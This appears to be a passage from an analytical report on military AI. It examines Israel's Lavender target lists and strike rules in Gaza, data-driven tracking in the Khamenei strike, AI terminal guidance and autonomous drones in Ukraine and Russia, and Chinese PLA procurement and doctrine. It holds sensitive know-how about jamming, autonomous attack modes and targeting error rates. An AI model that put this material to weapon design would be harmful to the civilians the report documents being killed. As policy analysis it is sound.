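The estimate is rough: if the sample contained 400 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. The threshold for listing someone probably matters more than sampling error. B. said that 37,000 was a peak and that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. Officers lowered the threshold on days when targets ran short. This added people with weaker evidence against them, so the longest list may well have had a higher error rate than the sample.

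+972 had earlier cited an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza, which is another reason to doubt the 10 per cent error rate. If the list was meant to contain only Hamas members, at most 81 per cent of its 37,000 names could have been correct. The inclusion of Islamic Jihad might explain the difference, but so might a very loose definition of membership.

B. spent the 20 seconds confirming that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. This check could not catch a male civilian marked by mistake. A source told the Post that being male was at times the only corroboration required, which supports B.'s account unless the two outlets spoke to the same person.

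One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. If each name took five hours, the 300 or so soldiers who staffed the target centre would need nearly 26 days, working 24 hours a day. The military could have reviewed some people carefully in the opening weeks, but probably not most of those on the list.

The officers also disagree about timing. +972 reports that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after the accuracy check. But an officer called E. said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. Another said the list was used most widely some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. If E. is right, most of these strikes came before the approval, and Lavender's part in them was smaller than the investigation suggests.

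The claim about civilian deaths has the strongest support. The Times found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October, military leaders authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. In earlier Gaza wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached 10. B. recalled a limit of 15 that fell to five after a week and then rose again, so practice may have varied.

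### The military's reply and the limits of outside evidence

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack. It says that analysts must verify each target independently and that commanders must weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike. It also says that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one.

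That last denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 presentation, in which Unit 8200's head of AI spoke of ranking people and setting a threshold. The rest of the statement may be compatible with the officers' accounts, because it is mostly about what the rules require, while the officers describe what people did. At least eight officers told the Times that the amount of checking varied between units. Three said that in some units, a listing in Lavender was enough to confirm someone as a militant. The military answered that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

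The military also argues that its tools have reduced civilian harm and made targeting more accurate. B., who criticised the bombing policy, still had more trust in a statistical method than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The argument is serious, but nobody has published an error rate for human analysts doing the same job. There may be no such rate for junior militants, since Israel did not routinely track them before the war. Without Lavender, the military would probably have had a much shorter list. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who supports Western use of AI in war, called the tools a game-changer for the pace of targeting but not for its quality.

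Outside evidence can establish the scale of the bombing and roughly who died in it. Airwars counted 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times its count for any comparable period elsewhere. United Nations figures cited by +972 show that 6,120 of those killed in the first month came from 1,340 families, which fits the reports of strikes on homes. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the military had apparently posted online by accident. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, gave population figures for each, and matched press descriptions of how officers estimated how many civilians were in an area.

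None of this shows which strikes began with a Lavender score, or whether a particular man killed was a militant. Gaza's health ministry does not separate fighters from civilians in its totals. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems, though the evidence suggests that the tools did more to speed up targeting than to make it more accurate. The military's records could answer most of the open questions if they show each person's score, the threshold used that day and the evidence an analyst opened before approving the strike.

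The legal criticism depends less on the exact error rate. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population creates a presumption of guilt, whereas the law of war presumes that people are civilians. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that found Lavender in breach of humanitarian law. A fixed limit on civilian deaths is a separate problem, because proportionality is a judgment about each target. If officers treated 20 civilian deaths as acceptable for any junior fighter, as +972's sources say, they skipped that judgment even if Lavender identified the fighter correctly.

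### Looser rules or lost control

The Israeli leadership chose many of the settings that put civilians at risk. After 7 October it decided that every member of Hamas's military wing was a target, regardless of rank, which required a list too long to compile by hand. Officers chose Lavender's threshold and training examples, and the high command set the limits on civilian deaths. When officers lowered the threshold, Lavender produced thousands more names, as it was designed to do. Automation bias may have affected some analysts, but it explains little in units where superiors had told analysts to accept the list.

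Later changes also suggest that the leadership could still steer the campaign. From 5 November 2023, a strike on a junior fighter that put more than 10 civilians at risk required special permission, unless the fighter was an immediate danger to Israeli troops. By late January the rule covered nearly all strikes that endangered that many civilians, except those on the most senior commanders. The military was also able to slow the bombing, from nearly 15,000 munitions a month in October and November to under 2,500 a month between February and May. The officers said American pressure and a shortage of bombs both contributed to the drop.

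An article published by RUSI argues that officers approve every target with near-comprehensive knowledge of who is there. The Times investigation contradicts this. Officers often estimated how many people were in a building by assuming that its residents had fled at the same rate as the rest of the neighbourhood, which they judged from phone activity. On 16 November 2023, Israel bombed a house in the Zeitoun district while targeting what it said was a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived in the house before the war. If a quarter of the district's residents had stayed, this method would have given an estimate of four people. There were 52 in the house, because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 died, according to two surviving brothers.

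The military chose to permit more harm when it set the limit at 20 deaths. It lost control over that harm when an estimate missed 48 people, because commanders cannot enforce their own limit without knowing who is inside. The military also rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, so officers had almost no way to discover how often the formula was wrong.

If those in charge learn of an error of this kind and carry on, that can amount to a decision to accept it. American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the formula from November 2023, and Israeli air force analysts urged more drone surveillance. Internal assessments record little or no action for at least several weeks. The same reasoning applies to Lavender's 10 per cent error rate, because although nobody intended any particular mistake, the officers who approved the list after seeing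 the sample accepted that it would contain thousands.

Control within the chain of command is harder to judge because the military and the officers disagree about what was authorized. The officers say they had approval to rely on Lavender alone, which would mean the leadership had control and used it to remove the check. The military says its policy forbade this. If so, the units that did it were out of its control, and it either didn't know or didn't stop them. One officer also told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped.

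Gaza is strong evidence that war weakens checks, since the military halved the corroboration it required for a Lavender score just as the number of targets rose. But it is poor evidence that competition between states weakens them, because Hamas had no comparable system and the officers describe fear of another attack, anger and pressure from above.

*Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) also treats political pressure as central, and argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026), a summary of that article by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Agency, reports that 48 hours into the war the chief of staff told the cabinet the military had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu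 asked why it was not 5,000. When the chief of staff replied that these were the approved targets, Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted the buildings flattened. If the account is accurate, the need for approved targets was still slowing the bombing, and software that produced them faster removed much of that restraint without anyone having to drop the approval requirement.

### The killing of Ali Khamenei

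Israel also used data-driven tracking at the start of the 2026 war with Iran, when an air strike killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at his compound in Tehran. Israel had hacked nearly all of the city's traffic cameras years earlier, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Berman in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*. Algorithms helped build "pattern-of-life" models of his bodyguards' usual movements. According to another account of the report, in The News International, the information on the guards included their addresses, working hours and routes to work, and one camera showed where they parked.

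Intelligence that Khamenei would meet senior officials on a Saturday morning determined the timing of the strike. According to Lawfare, the cameras and hacked phone networks then helped confirm that the meeting was going ahead. The CIA also had a human source. According to NDTV, the Financial Times described the killing as a political decision and not simply a technological achievement.

Khamenei's death is certain, but the account of how he was tracked is less so. The claim about the cameras comes from two unnamed people, and the detail about parking from one of them. Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating the same newspaper, so they don't independently confirm it. Intelligence services also have reasons to publicize what they can do. The role of AI is the least well supported part of the account. The News International, which stays close to the original wording, refers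 to "complex algorithms", while Hürriyet Daily News' *Israel hacked Tehran’s traffic cameras to track Khamenei* refers to artificial intelligence. Neither account indicates that software proposed Khamenei as a target, or that Lavender or the Gospel was involved.

If the report is broadly right, Israel spent years collecting data on one man's guards and still wanted a human source before it struck. An officer who defended the use of Lavender in Gaza told +972 that such effort was worthwhile only for senior commanders, and that the military had to accept the margin of error for junior militants. But more careful identification did not always mean fewer civilian deaths. Senior generals approved strikes on a handful of Hamas leaders that they knew would each endanger more than 100 civilians.

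## Ukraine and Russia: AI guidance when radio links are jammed

In Ukraine, either side can remove a human check on the other's strikes by jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot, whereas in Gaza Israeli commanders chose how much checking to give up. Drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to CSIS, and most need that link to fly, find a target and hit it.

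### Why jamming pushes software onto the drone

An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands the same way. A jammer fills those frequencies with noise, so the pilot loses the video, the controls or both. This often happens near the end of the flight, because soldiers put jammers on the vehicles and trenches they want to protect. The drone then crashes or drifts off course unless onboard software can take over. According to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units' hit rate had fallen to between 30 and 50 per cent, and to as little as 10 per cent for new pilots. The official named jamming as the main problem.

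The usual remedy for jamming is terminal guidance, in which the pilot picks the target and flies the drone most of the way before software takes over. In the systems that Breaking Defense described in March 2025, software guided the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres. Mex, a Ukrainian pilot interviewed for Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), attacked what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away and could not have hit it without this software.

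Armies also want AI guidance for reasons other than jamming. Pilots get tired and frightened, and many have had little training. According to CSIS, a strike by one small drone involves three to six people. A radio link can also reveal a drone's presence, since many detectors work by picking up its transmissions. This matters for control because it gives an army a reason to remove the link altogether, even where nobody is jamming it.

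Jamming creates strong pressure towards autonomy, but armies can also avoid it with drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable carrying the video and commands. The cable limits range and can snag, but radio noise cannot block it, and the pilot can turn the drone away until the last moment. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* found that these simpler drones dominated the battlefield while commanders waited for AI guidance to improve.

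### How much recall is lost

With terminal guidance, the period in which nobody can call off the attack is short. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres in about 4 to 36 seconds. The pilot has usually just seen the target, so the scene has little time to change.

A drone without a radio cannot be recalled after launch. At 100 kilometres an hour, a 20-kilometre flight takes 12 minutes, long enough for soldiers to leave a building or for a family to enter it. The law of war protects soldiers who try to surrender, but a program trained to identify soldiers may not recognise surrender, and nobody can call off the attack.

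Engineers can decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact. If it breaks off the attack, its owner keeps some control, but the enemy can defeat it by jamming it. If it continues, jamming no longer stops it, but its operator can't abort the attack either. The second setting is much more attractive in wartime. A Ukrainian drone analyst interviewed for 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026) described growing use of drones that can finish a mission after jamming has cut off the operator.

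Commanders can still limit where such a drone searches, for how long and for what kind of object. They have to set those limits before launch, so their control depends on how well they can predict what the drone will encounter. Predicting this is fairly easy over an empty field behind a trench line and much harder over a town.

### Delta, Brave1 and combat footage

Ukraine's system is in use long before a drone's final approach. Ukrainian forces use hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types. Delta, a battlefield network that grew out of a volunteers' map, lets them see where their own drones are, tell friend from foe, exchange messages and watch live video with AI analysis. It takes in data from reconnaissance drones, commercial satellites, acoustic sensors and allied intelligence. Civilians can also report what they see through a chatbot called eVorog.

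A drone loses its connection to Delta when the Russians cut its link, although the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told senators that Delta joins every drone, sensor and shooting platform in a single network. Delta can improve the choice of target before an attack, for instance by showing that friendly troops have moved into a wood. If they move in after the drone has lost contact, Delta's map will show them, but the drone won't receive the update and will continue its attack.

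Brave1, which the Ukrainian government launched in 2023, is the main route by which new drones and software reach the front. It gives grants to developers and connects them with military units. It also runs an online market where units can spend points earned for strikes confirmed on video. Manufacturers get feedback quickly because units can stop ordering a drone that keeps missing. But the system rewards confirmed hits, which are far easier to count than wrongful attacks avoided.

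CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine* found that Ukraine had concentrated on immediate tactical solutions without a cohesive strategy for military AI, and attributed this to limited management capacity and inexperienced political leaders.

Strike and reconnaissance videos also serve as training material. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, Ukrainian developers retrain publicly available AI models on combat data. No peacetime army has comparable data, because the footage shows the real terrain, weather and vehicles that the next drone will encounter. But the models learn least about the best-hidden targets, because a gun that no pilot or analyst noticed is not labelled in the training data.

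### Russia's drones and their foreign parts

Russia is building its own network, Svod, and its drone units already use Glaz/Groza, a software package from civilian developers. As in Ukraine, the useful tools grew from requests at the front. CSIS reports that Russia has effectively shelved a twenty-year-old plan for a large command system in favour of these tools. Civilian engineers and volunteers also developed the attack drone Molniya ("Lightning"), and the state paid for mass production once the drone had proved effective in combat. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) calls the civilian development phase the "garage" stage.

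Assessments of Russian drones' autonomy have changed quickly. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said in early 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield. That June, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* still described drones that needed an operator to identify their targets. By April 2026, Bondar had concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat, and that it had kept developing the drone despite civilian casualties.

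Her evidence is that Ukrainian technicians found no equipment in captured V2Us that would let an operator control them, but did find enough computing power for object-recognition software. The drones also chose targets and flew in coordinated groups where radio and satellite signals were blocked. This is good evidence of autonomy, though much of it comes from one side in the war. But Bondar's other CSIS paper, written with Matt Mande, says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest. Both claims can be true if the V2U can pick its own target once it arrives, while people still decide where to send it and what it should look for.

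Captured drones also show how much Russia depends on foreign electronics. Bondar's study covers 705 AI-relevant components, such as processors, memory and sensors. American companies made 69 per cent of the memory units, 57 per cent of the processors and 38 per cent of the sensors, while Chinese companies made less than 9 per cent of all the components. Ukrainian officials say that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Both figures can be right because a chip designed in California can reach Russia through a reseller in Hong Kong.

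Investigators have found one such product, a small Nvidia robotics computer that costs a few hundred dollars, in several Russian weapons. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in August 2026 that it had found one in a new cruise missile. It was made in March 2025, three years into the full-scale war and well after the West had imposed broad export restrictions. Nvidia denies selling the product in Russia and says it cannot trace every unit that passes through resellers.

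Russian developers also adapt open-weight language models, which anyone can download, from American, French and Chinese companies. Russia and Ukraine built their networks and drones separately, under different governments and with different allies, but both use electronics and software that are sold or freely available around the world. The claim that states develop these systems in parallel is therefore only partly true here.

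### Hit rates and hidden targets

The best-known performance figures come from another of Bondar's reports, CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. They are close to a prediction that was already circulating, and Kirichenko (2025) later reported the predicted numbers as an achieved result.

| Source | Hit rate without AI guidance | Hit rate with AI guidance | Status of the second figure |
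|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50%, or as low as 10% for new pilots | about 80% | Prediction |
| CSIS | 10–20% | about 70–80% | Reported result |
| Kirichenko, October 2025 | 30–50% | about 80% | Reported result |

An army needs on average five to ten drones for each hit at a hit rate of 10 to 20 per cent, but only one or two at 70 to 80 per cent. Even if the true gain were half as large, it would explain why units want the software.

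The size of the gain is less certain. Breaking Defense reported that Ukraine ordered nearly two million drones in 2024, of which only about 10,000 definitely had AI guidance. Because that is only about one drone in 200, the early results could easily reflect which crews received the software and which targets they chose. A fair test would compare drones with and without the software, flown by similar crews against similar targets under similar jamming. The sources also give different starting figures, 10–20 and 30–50 per cent, which suggests that they were measuring different things.

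Developers at the front are more cautious. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. CEPA reports that trees can confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes a glinting puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to double-check what it has locked on to.

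Matviyuk's figure is compatible with the high hit rates because it measures recognition, which comes before the attack. If the software can recognise fewer than 50 of 100 enemy vehicles in an area, and hits three-quarters of those it attacks, it will hit fewer than 38. A pilot has to find the vehicles it cannot recognise. Matviyuk thinks that automatic targeting suits large offensives, in which vehicles drive in the open. It may also suit air defence, since a drone in flight has no netting or branches to hide under. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports success rates as high as 95 per cent for AI-assisted interceptor drones.

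Camouflage is worse for civilians than these numbers show, because soldiers hide their vehicles and civilians generally do not. A program that recognises mainly what is in plain view could therefore find a farmer's truck more easily than an army one. This is a nuisance while a pilot is watching, but a drone searching alone could kill the farmer, and the strike would be recorded as a success in the hit rate.

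### Ten weeks in Zaporizhzhia

The fighting around Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine, suggests how fast the two sides adapt. By 2025 Ukraine was fitting AI guidance to short-range drones on a large scale, and in 2026 it did the same with longer-range ones, as Trench Art describes. The guidance made Russian jamming less effective. Russia was working on the same problem, and Ukrainian officials say it began testing autonomous drones against Zaporizhzhia in May 2026.

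Within weeks, in late June, Ukrainian units brought down AI-equipped Molniyas for the first time (sUAS News, *Ukraine’s Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped “Molniya” Drones for the First Time*, 2026). They used interceptor drones, which work against targets that jamming doesn't affect. On 3 July, *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* (Zakharchenko, 2026) reported that the new Molniyas were arriving in large numbers and might evade conventional drone detectors. Three days later, one exploded near a petrol station in the city, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

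Bondar called these the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an autonomous system. That seems to conflict with her April report, which mentions civilian casualties from the V2U. She may mean the first case with named victims and physical evidence.

The evidence comes from a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators who examined wreckage from Zaporizhzhia found cameras and Nvidia computers but no antennas for contact with an operator. The data on the computer was not encrypted, and Ukrainian experts say its code showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. They believe an operator sent the drone towards a particular petrol station and it then selected a propane tank as its target without the operator. It failed to get around a neighbouring building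 and exploded before it reached the tank.

Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones from the attack, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its own, the only part of the account that a company outside the war has verified. The absence of an antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering at the end. The software's target is less certain because identifying it depends on how Ukrainian experts read the code.

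If their reading is right, the weapon took a wrong path to the kind of target its operators wanted. A pilot with a video link might have seen people nearby and turned away, or might have flown around the building and hit the tank, with worse results. People decided to send an explosive drone to a city petrol station, and the ability to recall it would have helped only if someone had wanted to use it. The strike is therefore clear evidence that Russia gave up the ability to stop a weapon, but much weaker evidence that the weapon acted against its commanders' intentions.

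These deaths came less than ten weeks after the Russian tests began, and the first Ukrainian interceptions happened in between. By October, the next countermove was under discussion. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), Maksym Savanevskyi of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes AI guidance for drones, explained why jamming may lose its effect and what decoys can achieve. If decoys work, developers will presumably retrain their models to recognise them, and the other side will build better ones.

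Nobody can test a weapon thoroughly on that schedule. A model that developers train in June on images of green fields will be flying over snow by December. Such changes in conditions can make a model inaccurate without lowering its confidence. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. The Air Force general who described it blamed the training data. Its developers could take it back to the laboratory, whereas Russia and Ukraine do much of their testing in combat. An ordinary field trial might well have revealed that the Molniya could not get around a building, but the flaw emerged during use over the city of Zaporizhzhia.

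### Rules on paper and tests at the front

Ukraine says that people decide whether to attack. UNITED24 Media reports that the defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stages. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how the ministry would enforce the ban or grant an exception. In October 2026, Ukrainian soldiers repeated the official position in Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (2026), a report on drones that can find, follow and destroy a target by themselves.

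At least one Ukrainian test seems to have gone further. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, told New Scientist about a trial two years earlier near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. Ten quadcopters flew to the front and switched to what their makers called "Terminator" mode, in which they attacked anything they could detect in a set area. There was no link to them. People then flew other drones over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit.

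His account is the only evidence for this, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. Nobody could watch the attack through the drones' cameras, so the conclusion that the drones killed the soldiers is based on what the later flights found. On a busy front, artillery or another unit's drones could have left the same scene.

Kokhanovskyy is the chief executive of Aero Center, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The company's director, Matviyuk, had said three months earlier that an operator always commands the final strike "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". The two statements are compatible if the test was a one-off and Matviyuk was describing the company's normal products. But an outsider who relied on his assurance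 would not have known that a fully autonomous mode existed.

More recent tests are harder to treat as an exception. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine's forces are testing AI systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from them. Ukrainian brigades also use the Bumblebee, a drone that can work with or without a pilot, made by a company owned by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Whether such a drone is used within the rule depends on each crew on a given day, and a ministry in Kyiv cannot easily check that.

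Russia has promised much less. In 2023, a Russian diplomat at the United Nations said of human control, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different," according to Volpi Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Russia's use of drones without antennas is consistent with that position. Ukraine is probably still more restrained in practice, but the gap between what it declares and what it tests is wider than Russia's, because Russia has declared so little.

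The dates do not fit well with the idea that Russia dropped a safeguard and Ukraine followed. If Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukraine tried out full autonomy in mid-2024, months before Bondar said that no such weapons were in use. Jamming and a shortage of soldiers gave both countries the same reasons to experiment, regardless of the other's rules. Their rivalry has probably added pressure since then. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as soon as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

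Armies have so far held back from full autonomy at the front out of self-interest, because a drone that attacks anything it sees may attack its own side. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes full autonomy as perhaps technically possible but hardly desirable for the military. In June 2026 pilots were still flying most drones by hand until the final approach. This restraint is weaker far behind enemy lines, where an army has few or no troops of its own to hit. Russia has tested its autonomous drones on the city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukraine is testing its own in Crimea. In both places, many of those most at risk from a mistake are civilians.

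## China: military AI under party control and without recent combat

China last fought a large war in 1979, against Vietnam, so nobody outside the country has seen its military use AI against a real enemy. For the United States, Israel, Ukraine and Russia, outsiders have strike counts, casualty records, wreckage or officers' testimony. For China they rely on doctrine, newspaper articles, procurement notices and parades, which are much weaker evidence. These sources can show what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants and what it tells its officers, but not how often its software is wrong or whether anyone corrects it. Outsiders also cannot use them to test the claim that war weakens a state's checks. Nouwens (2025) concludes in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* that open sources are not enough to measure accurately how far the PLA has built AI into its forces.

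### Intelligentized warfare and attacks on a whole system

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a progression from mechanization (advanced machinery) through informatization (networks and data) to "intelligentization" (AI and other new technologies). Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA is now working on the last two together. It wants to collect vast amounts of data and analyse it with AI so that commanders can decide faster and strike more precisely.

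The PLA's choice of targets follows from a theory called system destruction warfare, which the Pentagon considers the main theory behind China's way of war. Under this theory, the PLA tries to paralyse an opponent by hitting what holds its forces together, such as sensors, communication networks and command posts. If ten missile launchers depend on one radar, destroying the radar may disable all ten. In a related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, AI helps find these weak points across land, sea, air, space and computer networks.

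Finding the weak point of an enemy network is harder for software than recognising a tank, and the answer is harder to check. To confirm that a relay station is the weak point of an air defence network, an analyst has to know how the whole network works, and the enemy hides most of that. Communication networks often carry civilian traffic too, so the harm from an attack is harder to foresee.

### What the PLA has tried to buy

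Probasco and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Most of the targeting requests concern finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few assessing damage after a strike. The PLA asked for software to recognise camouflaged soldiers, identify submarines from sonar data, help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter and calculate satellite orbits. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes another request, for a command system that uses a model from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to control groups of unmanned vehicles.

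The PLA's many requests for tools to track ships and submarines fit a possible war over Taiwan, in which it would have to find American vessels. They also suggest a system different from Israel's, which searched a densely populated territory for individuals. But the PLA also asked for facial and gait recognition, mostly for surveillance and guarding its own bases. Similar tools could help it track individuals in a war.

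A request shows what a military wants, but it may never get the product. Most of these projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for prototypes, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues point out that the Chinese term for "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection, so some requests may have nothing to do with weapons. The documents are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite them individually because they are sensitive, so its quotations are hard for outsiders to check.

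Contract awards are firmer evidence, because someone has agreed to supply the product. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, for contracts won by 1,560 organisations. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to draw commercial companies into defence work, and many newcomers won contracts, but state-owned firms and research institutes with long ties to the PLA still lead. Even an award does not show that the software works or that any unit uses it.

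### Parades, exercises and research papers

At a parade in September 2025, China showed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater and aerial drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. A parade can prove that an aircraft exists, but not how well its software makes decisions. Trade shows have similar limits. StrategyPage's *AI Equipped Weapons Proliferating* (2026) describes a 2024 sales presentation in which the arms manufacturer Norinco showed an entire brigade, with its armoured vehicles and drones, under the control of AI.

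Reports from exercises are more modest and more believable. *“数智参谋”的算法升级了* (2026), an article in the military's official newspaper, PLA Daily, profiles a unit that was improving its "digital staff officer". It describes mud from the training ground on the kit bag of the engineer in charge, who illustrated the old way of working with a calculation about armoured columns. These details suggest that soldiers have tried the software in the field, and that it helps with planning but does not nominate targets.

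Press accounts of research can present an experiment as a weapon already in service. CW Pakistan, a technology site, called a Chinese battlefield-command system a "deployment" and "a tangible and documented step forward" in a sentence that also described what such AI "could" do in the future.

| Capability | Best public evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and tracking ships, submarines and ground targets | Many procurement requests | The PLA wants it and is probably testing prototypes |
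| Planning software for staff officers | PLA Daily profile of one unit | At least one unit is developing it and has probably tried it in exercises |
| Drones that fly beside piloted jets | 2025 parade | The aircraft exist, but their autonomy is unproven |
| Coordinated drone groups | Procurement requests, and 67 drones flown together at a 2016 air show | Coordinated flight works when nobody is jamming it |
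| A brigade under AI control | Norinco's 2024 display | A manufacturer's claim |
| An AI "command brain" for whole operations | Writing by PLA researchers | An aspiration, which Nouwens places on a distant horizon |

### Scarce combat data and false reports

Ukrainian developers can retrain a model on last month's strike videos, but the PLA has no such footage of its own. One of its procurement requests was for rapid translation of Ukrainian texts, documents and images, which suggests that it is studying the war from outside. PLA researchers hope simulation can make up for the missing data. According to Nouwens, better simulators would train soldiers who have never fought and also produce data for the future command brain. But a simulated enemy behaves as its programmers expect, so a model trained against it may learn patterns specific to the simulator. Takshashila Institution's *What's so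 Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) argues that PLA writers often treat AI as a shortcut around missing combat experience, and that this may hide deeper problems in training and campaign planning.

Chinese officers know that AI models trained on poor data perform poorly. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. About 340 link AI to data quality or management, and the annual count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025. Some warn that a model trained on skewed data could direct fire at secondary targets, or score well in tests but perform badly in the field.

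Much of the data planning software needs comes from officers' reports, and officers have reasons to lie. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. The commission, chaired by party leader Xi Jinping, is the party body that commands the PLA. Five of the six members Xi appointed in 2022 are now gone. The official charges included corruption, endangering the party's absolute control and damaging the PLA's ability to fight, according to *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026). An officer who has watched superiors disappear may well report that every vehicle is ready even when some are not. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership evidently considers false reporting a real problem.

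These false reports can distort the advice of a program that recommends when to attack, which may rely on readiness and supply figures, but not the output of one that finds ships in satellite images, which does not use those figures. Lim therefore expects the worst damage in decision-support systems for senior commanders, which are also the systems that could best compensate for officers the leadership distrusts.

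Lim found no article that connects the purges, false reporting and the data behind military AI. The newspaper alone does not show whether nobody has noticed the connection or nobody is allowed to print it. Either way, the problem is harder to correct, because officers cannot openly discuss a fault caused by their leader's own campaign.

### Centralised command

System destruction is meant to cut enemy units off from their commanders. An opponent would try to do the same to China, and either local officers or machines would then have to decide without Beijing. Chinese writers accept that some authority must pass to lower levels. PLA Daily's *善于向“柔性指挥”要战斗力* (2026) calls for "flexible command", in which commanders delegate authority as conditions change, but only if command remains centralised and unified.

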